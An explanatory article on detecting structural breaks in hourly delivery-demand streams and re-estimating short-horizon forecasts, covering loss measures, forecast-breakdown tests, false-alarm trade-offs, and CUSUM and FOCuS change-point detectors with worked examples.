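# Detecting structural breaks in streaming demand data and re-estimating short-horizon forecasts

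## What is a structural break in a demand stream, and why does it damage short-horizon forecasts?

A structural break is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates a data series. Econometricians use the term mainly for changes in the parameters of a regression model. Statisticians call the date of the change a change point. A regime is the period between two change points, when the process is roughly stable. Breaks are a major cause of forecast failure because a forecasting model applies relationships estimated in one regime to the next. Much of the theory comes from macroeconomics, where forecasters work with monthly or quarterly figures. Delivery platforms, bike-share schemes, retailers and grid operators face the same problem with data that arrive every hour or every few minutes, and they often have only one night to notice that the previous day's model no longer fits.

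### A demand stream and its forecasts

Stuart, a European company that connects businesses with independent couriers, records the number of parcels to deliver in each of 294 areas of the United Kingdom. Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms*, treat every area as open from 9am to 11pm, which gives 15 hourly counts a day. Each area's series is a data stream because new observations keep arriving. Observations that enter the system together form a batch, which here is the 15 counts of one business day. Every night the company forecasts all 105 hourly counts for the next seven days. The horizon is the number of hourly counts from the last observation to the one being forecast, so it is 1 for the first hour of tomorrow, 15 for the last hour of tomorrow and 105 for the last hour of the seventh day. Local planners rely most on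 the first 15 forecasts, which they use to decide how many couriers they need the next day. In this literature, a short horizon ranges from a few minutes to about a week.

Most of what a forecaster can predict in such a stream depends on the time of day and the calendar. In Tower Hamlets, the London borough with the most orders, demand starts low at 9am, peaks between noon and 2pm, dips a little in the afternoon and reaches its highest point at 7 or 8pm, since most of the deliveries are food (Rombouts and Wilms, 2024, *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*). Demand is lowest on Mondays and highest on Fridays and Saturdays. Across the UK areas, Hu and colleagues fitted a model with only a trend and effects for hour and weekday to successive 30-day windows. It explained about 75% of the variation in early 2019 and often more than 85% later that year. After they removed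 those effects, the correlation between one hour's demand and the next was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. A break in the level or in the daily pattern therefore damages the part of the model that explains most of the variation in demand.

Large platforms have too many demand streams to check by hand, although a person could spot many breaks on a chart. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2025) estimates that a daily manual check takes about four minutes per area: three to run a statistical test and one to decide whether to retrain the model (re-estimate its parameters). That is about 60 hours a month for 32 London areas. At the same rate, the 294 UK areas would take about 550 hours a month, and large platforms easily have thousands of streams. People are also unreliable at the task. Earlier experiments by Kremer and colleagues found that forecasters overreact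 to errors in stable environments and underreact in unstable ones.

### What counts as a break

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as concept drift, where a "concept" is the distribution that the data follow at a given time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies drifts by how the new concept replaces the old. A sudden drift happens at one precise moment and is what econometricians call a structural break. In a gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate for a while, as when a supermarket sends its orders through the platform on some days, then on most days, then every day. An incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when a district fills with new flats over two years. In a recurrent drift, a past concept returns, such as the term-time demand of a university town.

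One-off deviations are not structural breaks. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes outliers and noise from concept drift. If an app fails for two hours, it leaves two unusual hourly counts, and demand then continues as before. A break differs from an outlier because it persists, which nobody can observe on the first day. For example, *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026), a library that generates artificial series for testing forecasts, lets users add a permanent level shift, which it classes as a change point, or a temporary one, which it classes as an anomaly. If the two shifts have the same size and starting date, they look identical until the temporary one ends. Any change-point detector, an algorithm that searches a series for breaks, therefore has to wait for some evidence of persistence or accept some false alarms.

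Seasonal swings can be much larger than breaks without harming forecasts. Friday evening may bring several times as many orders as Monday morning with no change in the underlying process, and a model with terms for hour and weekday already accounts for the difference. But the training history must be long enough to include the seasonal pattern. In their London study, Hu and colleagues retrained on only the latest 180 days. At the start of December, that window contains no previous December, so a pre-Christmas rise would affect the model's forecasts much as a break does.

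Known events need no detection, because someone can write them into the system beforehand. Hu and colleagues gave 25 December and 1 January their own terms in the UK model, since demand on those days is very low. For London, they scheduled retraining for bank holidays, the start of the main school holidays and the Wimbledon tennis tournament. They also let an engineer enter a retraining date for an area where a new business contract is about to start. Such a contract is both a known event and a structural break because, unlike a bank holiday, it changes demand permanently.

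### Which properties can break

The simplest break is a change in level, such as when orders average 100 an hour until one morning and 130 an hour from then on. A break in trend, say from growth of five orders a week to none, is harder to notice early, because the old and new paths start from the same point and separate slowly. The daily pattern can also break on its own. If the dinner peak moves from 8pm to 6pm, the day's total may stay the same while every evening forecast is wrong.

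A change in variance is an odder case because, under a symmetric loss (one that treats errors in both directions alike), the best point forecast does not depend on the variance of the errors. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) draws on this result, which comes from Christoffersen and Diebold. If the variance of demand doubles around an unchanged mean, the best point forecast stays the same but its average squared error doubles. A test applied to forecast errors can then signal a forecast breakdown, a lasting deterioration in the model's losses. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) counts a change in variance as a source of instability in its own right, even where the relation between predictors and outcome has stayed the same. When only the variance has changed, retraining will not improve the point forecast, but the planner may want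 more couriers in reserve.

Demand can also change in how it depends on its own past. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, work with a first-order autoregression, the simplest model of such dependence:

y(t) = γ + ρ·y(t−1) + ε(t)

In a simple model, demand each hour equals a constant γ, plus a fraction ρ of the previous hour's demand, plus a random error. Demand then fluctuates around an equilibrium mean of γ/(1 − ρ), which is 100 when γ = 20 and ρ = 0.8. The mean rises to 130 if γ rises to 26, which Castle and colleagues call a direct shift, or if γ stays at 20 and ρ rises to about 0.846, an induced shift. The induced shift also makes the effects of a busy hour last longer, so a forecaster who corrects only the level still has the wrong ρ. Castle and colleagues find that correcting only the level can produce worse forecasts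 than correcting nothing.

### A jump from 100 to 130

Suppose an area has averaged 100 parcels an hour for 180 days, ignoring the daily pattern, and one morning the average jumps to 130 and stays there. How long the forecast stays too low depends on how it uses past data.

Suppose first that a forecaster uses the mean of all the data and updates it every night. After a week, the sample holds 180 old days and 7 new ones, so the mean has closed only 7/187 of the gap, or less than 4%. At 101.1 parcels an hour, it is still almost 29 too low. After 30 days it has reached only 104.3, and it needs another 150 days to get halfway. The forecast remains wrong even though the model's parameters are updated every night, so routine updating does not by itself protect against breaks. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) makes the general point that a break can badly distort a mean forecast,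 because the mean depends on all the data before and after the change point.

A last-week forecast repeats the value from the same hour seven days earlier. For the first week after the break, it is 30 too low. From the eighth day it copies post-break data, so the bias disappears without a detector or retraining. However, the forecast is noisier than the long mean because it includes all of last week's random deviation. If the deviations are independent with variance σ², its expected squared error in a stable regime is 2σ², compared with little more than σ² for the long mean. An outlier also causes two errors, one when it occurs and another a week later when the forecast repeats it. Companies like this method because it is fast and needs no estimation, and the platform studies use it as a benchmark called "Naive".

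An autoregression fails in yet another way. Let the model have a fixed mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.8 on the last hour, and let the last observed hour already stand at the new level of 130. The forecast h hours ahead is

100 + 0.8^h × (130 − 100)

and its error is (1 − 0.8^h) × 30. One hour ahead the forecast is 124, only 6 too low. Two hours ahead it is 10.8 too low, five hours ahead about 20, and fifteen hours ahead about 29, nearly the whole of the jump. The latest observation carries the news of the break, but its weight shrinks with every step and the old mean takes over. A planner who judged this model by its next-hour errors would think the problem small, while the forecast for tomorrow evening had hardly moved.

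*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of theory and practice, attributes this weakness to all equilibrium-correction models, which return to an estimated long-run mean and include most autoregressions in economics. When the mean shifts abruptly, these models keep correcting towards the old one and produce large errors of the same sign. One remedy is to difference the model so that the fixed mean drops out. Several versions of this remedy reduce the model to a naive forecast, which the survey describes as often difficult to beat.

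Something similar can happen by accident. Castle and colleagues show that estimating an autoregression on data that straddle a break, without modelling the shift, pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1. If the estimate is exactly 1 and the model has no constant, the forecast equals the last observation, here 130, and the bias disappears. The forecasts may therefore be decent even if the model fits past data poorly. But if the last hour's count happened to be 150, every forecast for the coming week would also be 150.

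Models in production combine these components. For afternoon hours, the UK model of Hu and colleagues uses a trend, weekday and hour effects, and demand in the previous hour, at the same hour the day before and at the same hour the week before. Some of its inputs adapt within hours, but the estimated effects take months to adapt.

Sprangers and colleagues used a simulation to test how a forecasting method's use of history affects its response to a break. They generated monthly series of 144 observations, made copies with a single level shift of three times the typical standard deviation, and forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Their seasonal naive method, which repeats the last year, lost accuracy only if the break fell within that year. An automatic exponential-smoothing method, fitted to the whole history, lost a little accuracy after any break six or more months back, and far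 less than the other methods when the break was exactly six months back. A neural network whose input was the latest 18 observations was barely affected by older breaks but badly affected by recent ones. The data are artificial and monthly, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to hourly parcel demand. The design does isolate the effect of the break, since each pair of series is identical up to that point. The results also show that a method fitted to all the data need not adapt as slowly as the plain mean, provided that it gives recent observations more weight.

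### How large is the damage?

A forecast loss is a number that scores one forecast error. Squared error is (d − f)², where d is actual demand and f is the forecast. It gives the same score to over-forecasts and under-forecasts of equal size, and it weights large errors heavily. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it is measured in parcels rather than squared parcels.

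Platforms with busy and quiet areas often prefer a relative measure, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). The platform studies define it as the average of

100 × |d − f| / (|d| + |f|)

It runs from 0 to 100. Other authors divide by half the sum and get values up to 200, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues add a cost function, with values from Stuart, that charges 1.14 for each parcel the forecast is short and 0.54 for each parcel it is over. When the forecast is too low, the platform can be left without couriers for the extra orders and lose that business.

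| Actual | Forecast | Squared error | SMAPE term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 900 | 17.6 | 34.2 |
| 100 | 130 | 900 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| 130 | 100 | 900 | 13.0 | 34.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

For a given actual value, SMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. But if the forecast stays at the old level, a jump from 100 to 130 and a fall from 130 to 100 both score 13.0. Under the cost function, a forecast stuck at 100 after the jump costs 513 a day over 15 hours, while one stuck at 130 after the fall costs 243.

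With unequal costs, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the value that demand stays below with probability 1.14/(1.14 + 0.54), or about 68%, rather than the mean. For normally distributed demand, this value is roughly 5 parcels above the mean when the standard deviation is 10, and roughly 9 above when it is 20. A break in variance therefore changes the best forecast, which it did not do under squared error.

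When actual demand is zero, SMAPE is 100 for any forecast above zero, whether it is wrong by one parcel or by twenty, and undefined for a correct forecast of zero. Hu and colleagues got very high SMAPE values for quiet mornings in the calm period before the pandemic, even though their model over-predicted those hours by less than one parcel on average relative to two of its benchmarks. SMAPE also tends to fall as volume rises. Across the 32 London areas, they found a correlation of −0.92 between total demand and SMAPE. If demand jumps from 20 to 130 and the forecast moves from 15 to 110, the error grows from 5 parcels to 20 while the SMAPE drops from 14.3 to 8.3.

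## Should one monitor the demand series, the model's parameters or its forecast errors?

A monitoring system can look for breaks in the demand counts, the forecasting model's estimated parameters, or its forecast errors. Signed errors, actual demand minus the forecast, show whether the forecasts are too low or too high, while a loss, such as the squared error, shows only how inaccurate they are. A break in demand does not always appear in all of these series, and a change in one of them does not always mean that the forecasts need correcting.

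### Monitoring demand

The case for monitoring the data is strongest when the change itself matters more than forecast accuracy. In water networks, for example, an engineer wants to find the leak and cares little about how accurate a pressure forecast is. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) considers this setting and argues that a model's loss is only loosely linked to changes in the data. The loss may not reflect a real change if the model is too simple, and it may rise after an irrelevant one. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, also concludes that loss-based detectors can miss changes that do not affect what the model learns.

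Demand-side data can also give an early warning. Katz (2026), in *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets*, notes that searches and web traffic may reveal interest in travel sooner than bookings do. A delivery platform could monitor app visits in the same way. Monitoring the demand counts themselves gives little head start over monitoring forecast errors, because the platform already has a forecast for each hour and can compute the error as soon as that hour's count arrives.

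Raw demand is hard to monitor because most of its variation is normal. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, simulated seasonal series with a change in level, trend or autoregressive coefficient. They applied the same kind of detector to the raw data and to the one-step-ahead errors of an ARMA model, which forecasts from past values and past errors. The detector usually reacted faster to the errors, because seasonal swings inflated its estimate of normal variation in the raw data. The comparison favored the errors, since the researchers did not remove the seasonal pattern from the raw data first. But a platform that subtracts the usual count for each hour and weekday before testing is already monitoring the errors of a simple forecasting model.

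### Monitoring the parameters

Monitoring the model's parameters helps diagnose a break. In the autoregression of the previous section, a rise in the constant γ and a rise in the coefficient ρ can lift mean demand by the same amount but need different corrections. Estimating the model separately before and after a candidate date, as in Chow's 1960 test, can distinguish the two.

Monitoring the model's parameters requires enough post-break data to estimate the model again. Grundy and colleagues point out that this takes at least as many observations as the model has parameters, and at least one full season if the model is seasonal. In their example from English hospitals, the trend in the monthly share of emergency admissions related to gallstones changed in 2017. They estimate that a method that refits the seasonal model would have needed at least 24 months to signal the change. A detector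 applied to the forecast errors needed four months, and one applied to the squared errors needed two.

Parameter tests can also signal a break when only the predictors have changed. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) generated artificial outcomes from an equation with constant coefficients, using actual US unemployment as the predictor. A standard stability test rejected constant coefficients in every simulation because the behavior of unemployment had changed over time. Their test of forecast losses did not produce this false alarm. In a demand model, an unusually hot summer could have the same effect on a parameter test.

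But a change in the predictors is sometimes a good reason to retrain. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) shows that such a change can alter the best-fitting linear regression, although it does not alter the best decision tree. If each extra degree of temperature adds more ice-cream orders than the last, the best straight line is steeper for a hot summer than for a cool one. Giacomini and Rossi's simulation could not show this effect because the true relationship in it was a straight line.

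### Monitoring errors and losses

Forecasters usually want to know about a break only if it harms the forecast. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should respond to harmful changes and ignore benign ones, which need neither an expert's attention nor retraining. Hu and colleagues take the same view for delivery platforms. In their London system, the forecast for one area can draw on past demand in all 32 areas. Monitoring every input would mean tracking dozens of series for each model, whereas its losses form a single series.

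Monitoring forecast errors also requires no knowledge of how the model works. Royal Mail gave Grundy and colleagues the daily errors of its parcel forecasts for one delivery office, but not the forecasts or the parcel counts. The researchers treated July to October 2020 as the normal period and began monitoring on 1 November. Detectors for the signed and squared errors both raised an alarm on 2 December, when the Christmas peak began.

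The monitored errors must come from actual forecasts, not from the model's fit to past data. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, tested several signals on 47,982 monthly series. A measure of how well the model fitted its estimation data did not predict when its forecasts would deteriorate, so Katz based the monitoring on realised losses.

Business forecasters have long monitored signed errors, which, unlike squared errors, show whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low. In 1964 Trigg proposed a tracking signal that divides a smoothed average of the signed errors by a smoothed average of their absolute values. It stays near 0 while over- and under-forecasts balance, and approaches 1 or −1 when nearly all errors have the same sign. In a 2025 article on detecting shifts rapidly, Hendry and co-authors conclude that a run of growing one-step errors with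 the same sign most likely reflects a sudden shift.

### Giacomini and Rossi's breakdown test

Giacomini and Rossi define a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. Suppose a forecaster fits a model of daily demand to m = 180 days by least squares and then uses it, unchanged, to forecast the next n = 30 days. The in-sample squared errors average 100. For each later day t, the surprise loss is the new loss minus that average:

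SL(t) = L(t) − L̄

If the model is reliable, the surprise losses should average about zero. Let the out-of-sample squared errors average 160, so that the mean surprise loss is 60. The test statistic is

√n × (mean surprise loss) / σ̂

where σ̂ reflects how much the losses vary and how strongly they depend on one another over time. In this set-up, and if the losses have a stable variance, σ̂ is their standard deviation multiplied by √(1 + n/m). The extra factor allows for the uncertainty in the in-sample average. With a standard deviation of 150 and no dependence between days, σ̂ is 162 and the statistic is 2.03. It exceeds 1.645, the critical value for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, so the test indicates a breakdown. The same averages over only ten days would give 1.23, and no rejection.

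Part of the surprise loss arises even without a break, because least squares chooses parameters to minimize the in-sample squared errors. For a linear model with k parameters and error variance σ², this overfitting adds about 2σ²k/m to the mean surprise loss. With ten parameters, it accounts for 11 of the 60, and the corrected statistic of 1.65 barely passes. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the uncorrected test raised too many false alarms when the model was fitted to only 50 observations, and the correction removed most of the excess.

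The test is retrospective. The forecaster chooses the dividing date, waits for a complete evaluation period and tests once. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to that single test, so a platform that repeated it every night would be more likely to raise a false alarm at some point. Hu and colleagues add that the test requires the entire history, which a streaming system may not have available.

### A change in mean loss at a known date

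The 180 in-sample losses and the 30 out-of-sample losses can be placed in one series. *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) shows that if the forecaster keeps the model fixed, the square of Giacomini and Rossi's statistic is equivalent to an ordinary F-test for a change in the mean of that series after day 180. Giacomini and Rossi's test therefore assumes that the forecaster knows when the losses changed. If they rose only on day 196, half of the out-of-sample losses come from before the rise, and the mean surprise loss is half as large as if they had risen right after day 180. Perron and Yamamoto's tests search over many possible dates for the change.

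They also recommend estimating the model once, on an early stable period, and then keeping it fixed. Forecasters usually prefer a rolling scheme, which refits the model on the latest window, or a recursive one, which refits it on all data so far. Both help the forecasts adapt to a break, which makes the break harder to detect. After a break in the coefficient of a simple regression, the expected loss rises under all three schemes. It stays high under the fixed scheme but falls under the other two as post-break data enter the estimates.

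The problem is worse in models that include past demand, because Castle and colleagues showed that a break within the estimation data pushes the coefficient on past demand towards 1. The errors then resemble the differences between successive observations, so a permanent jump produces only one large error. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, some tests became less likely to detect a break as the break grew, and in the worst cases their power fell to zero.

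A platform could monitor a frozen copy of the model while it updates the model that produces the forecasts. The frozen copy would reveal more breaks, but a rise in its losses would not prove that the live forecasts had become worse.

### Where the targets disagree

The table gives the long-run value of each series after a change in demand. It uses the same hourly autoregression as before, with fixed parameters, an equilibrium mean of 100, a coefficient of 0.8 and random errors with variance 100.

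| Change | Mean demand | True constant γ | Mean next-hour error | Mean squared next-hour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Level rises by 30 | 130 | 26 | 6 | 136 |
| Noise variance doubles | 100 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Noise variance falls to 64 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 64 |
| Level rises by 30 and noise variance falls to 64 | 130 | 26 | 6 | 100 |

After the first hour, the model absorbs most of the rise in level because it uses the latest count. Grundy and colleagues give the general rule for this model that a shift of δ in demand shifts the next-hour errors by δ(1 − φ), where φ is the coefficient on the previous hour. Exponential smoothing, which moves its forecast by a fraction α of each error, eventually absorbs the whole shift. If α is 0.2, the average error is 30 in the first hour, 24 in the next and about 3 ten hours after the first. A detector has only those few hours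 to react. Grundy and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because no alarm is needed once the forecast has recovered.

But a model's forecasts can adjust to a break at one horizon and not at another. The fixed autoregression's forecasts for 15 hours ahead are still about 29 parcels too low, and their mean squared error rises from roughly 280 to 1,100. A planner who needs tomorrow evening's forecast should monitor the losses at that horizon.

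An increase in noise alone raises the forecast loss, even though no parameter of the mean has changed. Giacomini and Rossi accept that their test cannot distinguish this case from a change in the relationship being modelled, so the right response to an alarm may be a larger reserve of couriers rather than a new model.

A drop in noise reduces the loss, and researchers disagree on whether that should trigger an alarm. Giacomini and Rossi use a one-sided test by default, and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) treats drift detection as a search only for increases in error. The London system of Hu and colleagues tests for a change in either direction, so it can recommend retraining a model whose forecasts have improved. A two-sided test can flag a fall in losses from 100 to 64, so that the benchmark can be lowered. If it isn't lowered, a later return to 100 looks normal. A two-sided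 test can also catch a break that lowers SMAPE while the errors grow, which a one-sided test on SMAPE would miss.

In the table's last row, the lower noise exactly offsets the squared bias, so a monitor of squared errors has nothing to detect, even though the forecasts are on average 6 parcels too low. Perron and Yamamoto cite such offsetting breaks as one difference between loss tests and parameter tests, and regard the two as complementary. A monitor of signed errors would also detect the bias.

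The composition of demand can change without a visible change in the total. *Lead Times in Flux* (2025) studies lead times on Airbnb, meaning the time between booking and stay. For domestic trips to Miami, the mean lead time in 2020 was almost the same as in 2018, but the distance between the two years' distributions was about 0.11, on a measure that is 0 when they are identical. In San Francisco, the mean rose by only about 3%, but the distance exceeded 0.16. More bookings came either very early or very late.

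Such a shift can badly distort a forecast that relies on advance orders. Suppose customers normally place 40% of a day's 1,000 orders by the previous evening, so the platform divides the orders in hand by 0.4. If that share rises to 50% and the total stays at 1,000, the platform divides 500 by 0.4 and forecasts 1,250. The total demand series contains no break, but the forecast losses rise at once. If the forecasting model doesn't use advance orders, neither the demand series nor the losses change, and only a monitor of the shares would reveal the shift. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) models which shares gain after a break, by how much and how fast. The model takes the date of the break as given, so it does not replace a detector.

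### The wait for a loss

One cannot compute a forecast's loss until the actual demand is known. On Monday night, a platform such as Stuart forecasts demand for every hour up to the following Monday night, so it must wait seven days to score the last of these forecasts.

A longer forecast horizon delays the check on a retrained model, but not the detection of a new break. If demand jumps on Tuesday morning, Tuesday's counts reveal the errors in both the forecasts made the night before and those made a week earlier. If the platform retrains on Tuesday night, it can score the new model's next-day forecasts on Wednesday night, but its seven-day-ahead forecasts only on the following Tuesday. Until then, all the seven-day-ahead losses come from the old model, and they stay high whether or not the retraining worked. The London system of Hu and colleagues monitors next-day forecasts, so each daily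 batch supplies the losses for all 60 quarter-hourly forecasts made the night before.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test for rising error that uses only the model's inputs, so it could help where outcomes arrive late. It cannot help if customers start to order more while every input stays the same.

### The cost of a missed break

A platform has to choose a false-alarm rate whichever series it monitors. In *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2019) argue against routinely setting it at 5%. The Bank of England forecasts they studied had only about 30 quarterly errors since the Great Recession, and with so few data a 5% test can miss a break for years. They monitor the mean signed error, partly because it makes the source of a break easier to identify.

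Their method starts from a table with two states, break or no break, and two actions, changing the model or leaving it alone. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing. The best false-alarm rate α then minimises

α × C + (1 − P) × M

where C is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a missed break and P is the probability of detecting the break, which rises with α. Suppose a break moves a normally distributed test statistic up by two standard deviations. The usual 5% test detects it 64% of the time. If the two mistakes cost the same, the best rate is 16%, which raises the chance of detection to 84%. A rate of 5% is best only if a false alarm costs about 3.6 times as much as a missed break. In simulations by Chiu and colleagues, choosing the rate by cost led to lower losses than a fixed rate in most of the cases they tried.

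The formula gives equal weight to the two states, which suits a central bank that already suspects a problem better than a platform that tests hundreds of areas every night. If a break occurs on one night in a hundred, and false alarms and missed breaks are equally harmful, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. The platform can also test again the next night, so a missed break may lead to only one more day of bad forecasts.

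Katz applies a similar comparison to replacing a model's form rather than re-estimating its parameters. The forecaster multiplies the probability that the current form is inadequate by the saving per period from a better one and the number of periods the saving would last. With a probability of 0.3 and a saving of £40 a day for 30 days, the expected saving is £360, so a £500 replacement is not worthwhile even if the rise in losses is statistically significant.

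## How does a change-point detector work on data that keep arriving?

An offline change-point method divides a finished series into regimes. An online method processes observations as they arrive and raises an alarm when they suggest a change. Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes*, divide the field into these two groups. An analyst looking back at 2020 has months of data on both sides of a break and can date it closely. A delivery platform on the second night after a break has only 30 hourly counts since the change and has to decide whether to act on them.

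According to *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021), an online method must decide after every observation whether a change has occurred, and must be able to run indefinitely in fixed memory. It should also process observations as fast as they arrive. This is hard for a small computer on a satellite that searches for gamma-ray bursts, but easy for a platform with 15 counts a day per area.

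### Why a standard test fails when repeated every night

One obstacle to running a standard break test each night on all the data so far is that the test needs observations after the break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, note that standard tests typically hold back the last 5% to 15% of the sample. With 180 days of history, that is 9 to 27 days, so the test could not find a break from last weekend.

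Repeating the test does more harm, because the usual 5% false-alarm rate applies to only one test. If each nightly test used only new data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51% after two weeks. Tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly. For a simple test of a mean, repeated after each of several equal batches, it is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty.

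Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) conclude in *Monitoring Structural Change* that a one-shot test, repeated each time new data arrive, will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This happens because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum of n independent errors divided by √n sooner or later exceeds any fixed limit, even though the errors average zero.

The forecaster can limit false alarms in two ways. One is to keep the threshold constant and high enough that false alarms are rare, although one will come eventually. This approach is usually judged by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. The other is to raise the threshold over time, so that the probability of ever getting a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

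### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, normally has a constant threshold. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and it is still one of the most popular detectors. Its input z is a standardised value, here an hour's forecast error divided by the normal standard deviation of the errors. Starting from S₀ = 0, each new value updates a single number:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Engineers call k the reference value and h the decision interval (JMP, *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*). Subtracting k makes the sum drift downwards while demand is stable, and the floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise. After a large enough rise in demand, z exceeds k on average and the sum climbs.

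Suppose a forecast stays at 100 parcels an hour and its errors normally have a standard deviation of 20. Demand jumps to about 130 after the fifth count. The calculation below uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Count no. | Parcels | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 118 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 96 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 104 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
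| 6 | 126 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 142 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 112 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 138 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 134 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at the tenth count. The largest single error is 2.1 standard deviations, so a rule that reacted only to errors above three would have missed the break. The sum also suggests a date for the break, which is the last time it was at zero, in this case after the fifth count. To catch falls in demand as well, the forecaster runs a second sum with −z in place of z. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets up its charts with two such sums.

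The choice of k depends on the size of the shift the forecaster expects. If the errors are normal with variance 1 and a break raises their mean from 0 to μ, each new value z adds μ(z − μ/2) to the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a shifted mean explains the data than an unshifted one. Dividing by μ gives z − μ/2, which is what CUSUM accumulates when k = μ/2. In the example, k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, or 20 parcels.

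If the forecaster overestimates the size of a change, the detector can miss it. Suppose the forecaster expects a rise of 60 parcels and sets k at 1.5. The sum in the example is then only 0.6 after the tenth count. The true rise of 30 parcels is 1.5 standard deviations, so z − k averages zero after the break and the sum does not tend to climb. Romano and colleagues warn more generally that Page's method can have almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size.

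A moving window has a similar weakness. The detector adds up the latest w standardised errors and divides the sum by √w. With w = 50, a shift of one standard deviation lifts this statistic to about 7 once the window contains only errors from after the shift, but a shift of 0.2 lifts it only to 1.4, which is within the normal range. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues with these sizes, the window missed the smaller shift. A longer window would have caught it but reacted more slowly to the larger one.

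### FOCuS: every size of shift at once

A forecaster could run a dozen CUSUMs side by side, each with its own k. FOCuS, short for Functional Online CuSUM, gives the same result as running one for every possible k. Romano and colleagues turned Page's update of a number into an update of a whole function of the shift size μ:

Q_t(μ) = max(0, Q_{t−1}(μ) + μ(z_t − μ/2))

The test statistic is the maximum of this function. After the ten counts above, Q is 5.1 at μ = 1, as in the CUSUM table, and 1.8 at μ = 3. Its maximum is 5.8, at μ = 1.52, which corresponds to a rise of about 30 parcels, a size the user didn't have to specify in advance.

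A computer cannot store Q separately for every μ, but it doesn't need to. The function consists of a few quadratic pieces, and each piece belongs to one possible date for the break. For upward shifts, the ten counts leave only these:

| Assumed rise, parcels an hour | Best-fitting date of the break |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 | After count 2 |
| 12 to 52 | After count 5 |
| 52 to 54 | After count 6 |
| 54 to 72 | After count 8 |
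| More than 72 | No break yet |

The missing dates, such as the one after count 4, are not the best explanation for a rise of any size, so FOCuS deletes them permanently. This deletion, called functional pruning, is safe because each new observation z adds the same amount, μ(z − μ/2), to the score of every earlier date. A date that scores lower than another at some μ will therefore always score lower at that μ. The number of surviving dates grows on average with the logarithm of the length of the series. Processing the millionth observation takes roughly as much work as evaluating 15 quadratics, while a direct search would compare nearly a million dates.

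*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes software for R and Python that extends the method. The paper also explains the pruning rule geometrically. If you plot the running total of the data against time and stretch a rubber band around the points, only dates at the corners of the band can ever be the best break date. The rule also works when the mean before the break is unknown. The statistic then compares the best-fitting pair of means with a single mean for the whole series.

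A short demonstration used 100 simulated observations with mean 0, followed by 50 with mean 1, all with variance 1. With a threshold of 20, the detector raised an alarm at observation 141. The break was hard to detect partly by chance, because the post-break observations up to then averaged only 0.86. Among the candidate dates listed, observation 99 fits best, one observation away from the true break.

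The user still has to choose the threshold, and the software paper sets it by simulation. The user generates many series without a break, records the highest value that the statistic reaches in each, and uses the 99th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. For 500 series of 100,000 observations, and a detector that looks only for increases, the threshold was 31.2. At 15 counts a day, a platform would take about 18 years to collect 100,000 observations, so a 1% risk of a false alarm over that period is a strict standard.

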